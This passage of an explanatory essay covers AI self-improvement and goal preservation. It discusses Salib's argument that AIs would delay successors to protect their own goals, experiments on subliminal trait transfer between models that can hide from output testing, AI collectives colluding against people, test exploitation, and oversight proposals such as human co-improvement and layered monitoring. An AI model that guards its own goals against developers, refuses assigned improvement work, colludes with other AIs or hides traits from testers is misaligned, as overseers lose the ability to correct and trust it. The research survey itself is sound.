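Even then, AI1 and AI2 might want different things, because training doesn't always produce a system that pursues the score. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which took one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect them all. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. Similarly, AI1 might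 have come to value bending metal into clips, while AI2 might discover that casting them is more efficient and come to value casting. AI1 would regard that as a failure however many clips AI2 made. To pass on its own learned goal, AI1 would have to find it among billions of weights.

An AI's behaviour would depend on the order in which it learns to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so and to align a successor. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

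One objection is that some improvements, such as running more copies or moving to faster chips, pose little risk to an AI's goals. Salib replies that a copy with the goal "maximise the metal that I bend" would be a rival, and that a much faster mind might develop different priorities. But an AI could limit the risk from copies by deleting each one after a single task, and faster chips leave the weights unchanged. It might gain a great deal from copies and faster chips before it needed a new kind of successor.

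An AI might also accept the risk that its successor would not share its goals. Suppose the successor would be k times as effective as the AI, would share its goals with probability p, and would otherwise achieve nothing the AI values. Building it is then worthwhile when pk is greater than 1, so for a tenfold gain, a probability just over 10% would be enough. An AI that expected its developers to replace it anyway would lose even less by building a successor.

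The most serious objection is that the decision may not belong to the AI. A participant in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that once AI systems can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI already helps build its successors because people assign it the work, and progress has accelerated rather than levelled off. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which applies only if AI systems get their way, but it suggests that their preferences have not determined how fast AI improves. Developers would also probably replace a model that refused such work with one that cooperated.

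Even if Salib is right, the protection would be temporary. An AI that learned to align successors with its own goals could resume improving, and those goals might be ones no person wanted. Salib therefore rates cases where AI solves alignment early as highly dangerous. Simple goals might also be easier to pass on than complicated human values, in which case caution would hold back the AI systems people would prefer.

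### What models have inherited in experiments

Developers often train AI models on text that other models wrote, so researchers can test whether traits pass between them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could acquire a teacher's traits from data that had nothing to do with those traits. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

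1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before, although no training example mentioned an animal. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In their experiments, it occurred only if the teacher and student had started as the same model or as models that behaved very similarly.

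They also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. If the two models share their starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher on average. A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix that describes how changes in the weights affect the outputs. The student's outputs at first differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. A step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

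Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative, whatever the outputs are about. If the models started with different weights, the same change could mean something quite different in each, and the argument would fail.

Chauhan and Shah studied this in small networks that recognise handwritten digits (*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, 2026). The student saw only random noise and learned to match three teacher outputs unrelated to digits. It then recognised 54% of digits, compared with 10% by chance. When faster training moved the teacher too far from the shared starting weights, the student recognised only about 10%, though the teacher still recognised 95%.

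In language models, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the instructions used in training and in 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model. Number lists may also be an unusually limited way to pass on traits, because later work found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models with different architectures.

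A seed AI would involve many generations, and Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls through ten. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 56% in the next generation and 21% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, the preference lost about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because many of the teachers' answers passed the filter, so the decay might typically be faster.

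They also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted in the direction that distinguished the owl-loving teachers. When they removed the usual instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted on every question. A tester who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the preference was gone.

A developer could try to find such a trait in the training data. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared filtered data with clean answers to guess the topic of a hidden bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher model had produced the data and 0.46 when they did not.

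The experiments show that a successor can inherit a trait that neither its makers nor its predecessor chose to pass on. They don't confirm Bostrom's argument, because a liking for owls is not a final goal and none of these models was trying to preserve anything. Inheritance through lists of numbers would probably matter less for a successor trained from new random weights, but ordinary training text and the grades that AI systems give its answers could still pass on a predecessor's tendencies more directly.

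### What a collective would pass on

If 1,000 AI agents trained their own successor, its goals would result from their combined work, although no agent had chosen those goals. Tomašev and colleagues note that a group can have different motives from its members, as a corporation does.

Voting might not give the group a definite goal. Suppose three equal factions rank three possible successors as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two-thirds of the agents prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever successor they choose, a majority would rather have another, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Goal preservation gives each faction a reason to defend its own goals, but it doesn't determine which goals the group should keep.

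The agents might bargain instead. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to deal with it. A collective of such agents might pass on a compromise between their goals that none of them started with.

If a group of AI systems designed a successor, some members would probably influence it more than others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments in which a student model learned from data supplied by one model, with another model as its teacher. The data affected how much bad behaviour the student acquired, but the teacher largely determined what kind of bad behaviour it was. If this holds more widely, the agents that guide a successor's training could shape its character more than those that write its training data.

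Selection could also favour a trait that nobody wanted. Suppose agents with some trait get 5% more of their work accepted as training data each generation, and the trait spreads in proportion. If 1% of agents have it at first, about 10% would have it after 50 generations and 94% after 150. The trait could be real skill or a trick for exploiting the tests, like the one Eurisko's heuristic H59 used.

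Diversity might slow this kind of inheritance. In Chauhan and Shah's small networks, a student that learned from several teachers with different starting weights inherited almost nothing, because their influences cancelled out. Copies of one model would probably reinforce each other instead, so a group of them might pass on their traits about as reliably as a single system.

Salib argues that AI systems could also agree not to improve themselves, since some research suggests that they can cooperate more easily than people can. But a single system that broke the agreement could build the successor the others feared. The same ability could help AI systems collude against people.

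### Proposals for guiding what successors inherit

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want people to stay involved in every round of AI improvement. Developers would train and test AI for its ability to work with human researchers, from choosing problems to analysing failures, instead of building AI that does research alone. People would become more capable too, and could steer each successor. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer and faster than autonomous self-improvement.

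Human review could make good goals much more likely to survive. If each generation has a 10% chance of losing them, they survive ten generations 35% of the time. If people catch and repair four-fifths of the losses, the chance of loss falls to 2% per generation and the goals survive 82% of the time. But people would have to notice the losses, and the owl experiment shows that a trait can be invisible under one set of instructions and appear under another.

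The claim about speed is convincing while AI lacks research judgement. It weakens as AI improves, because companies would have a growing incentive to leave people out, as Gwern described. Weston and Foerster themselves expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself.

*The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) proposes that a seed AI should raise human intelligence to match its own before each new round of improvement. Cortese thought this would avoid the need for a goal that never decays. But raising human intelligence is itself a goal that the AI would have to keep through every round. Changing human brains would also be far slower than changing software.

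Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling how agents deal with each other, which suits a collective that nobody designed as a whole. Agents would trade in a market with limited access to the outside world. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Agents doing risky work would deposit money and lose it if they caused harm through malice or negligence. If agents started creating new agents unusually fast, or test scores suddenly jumped, the market could restrict their computing power or turn off tools for self-modification.

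These rules would limit what a collective could do even if nobody knew its goals, whereas Weston and Foerster rely on people to understand and guide the research. The two approaches could work together. But safety checks cost money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones unless customers paid more for certified safety. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents could make more decisions than human reviewers could check.

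They therefore propose four layers of defence: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. If each layer missed one dangerous development in ten, and their failures were independent, only one in 10,000 would get through. The failures might not be independent if the monitors and the agents ran on the same foundation model, because both could have inherited the same flaw. The market rules would also not cover research agents inside a single company, where AI now does most of its work on its own successors, unless the company or a regulator applied them there.
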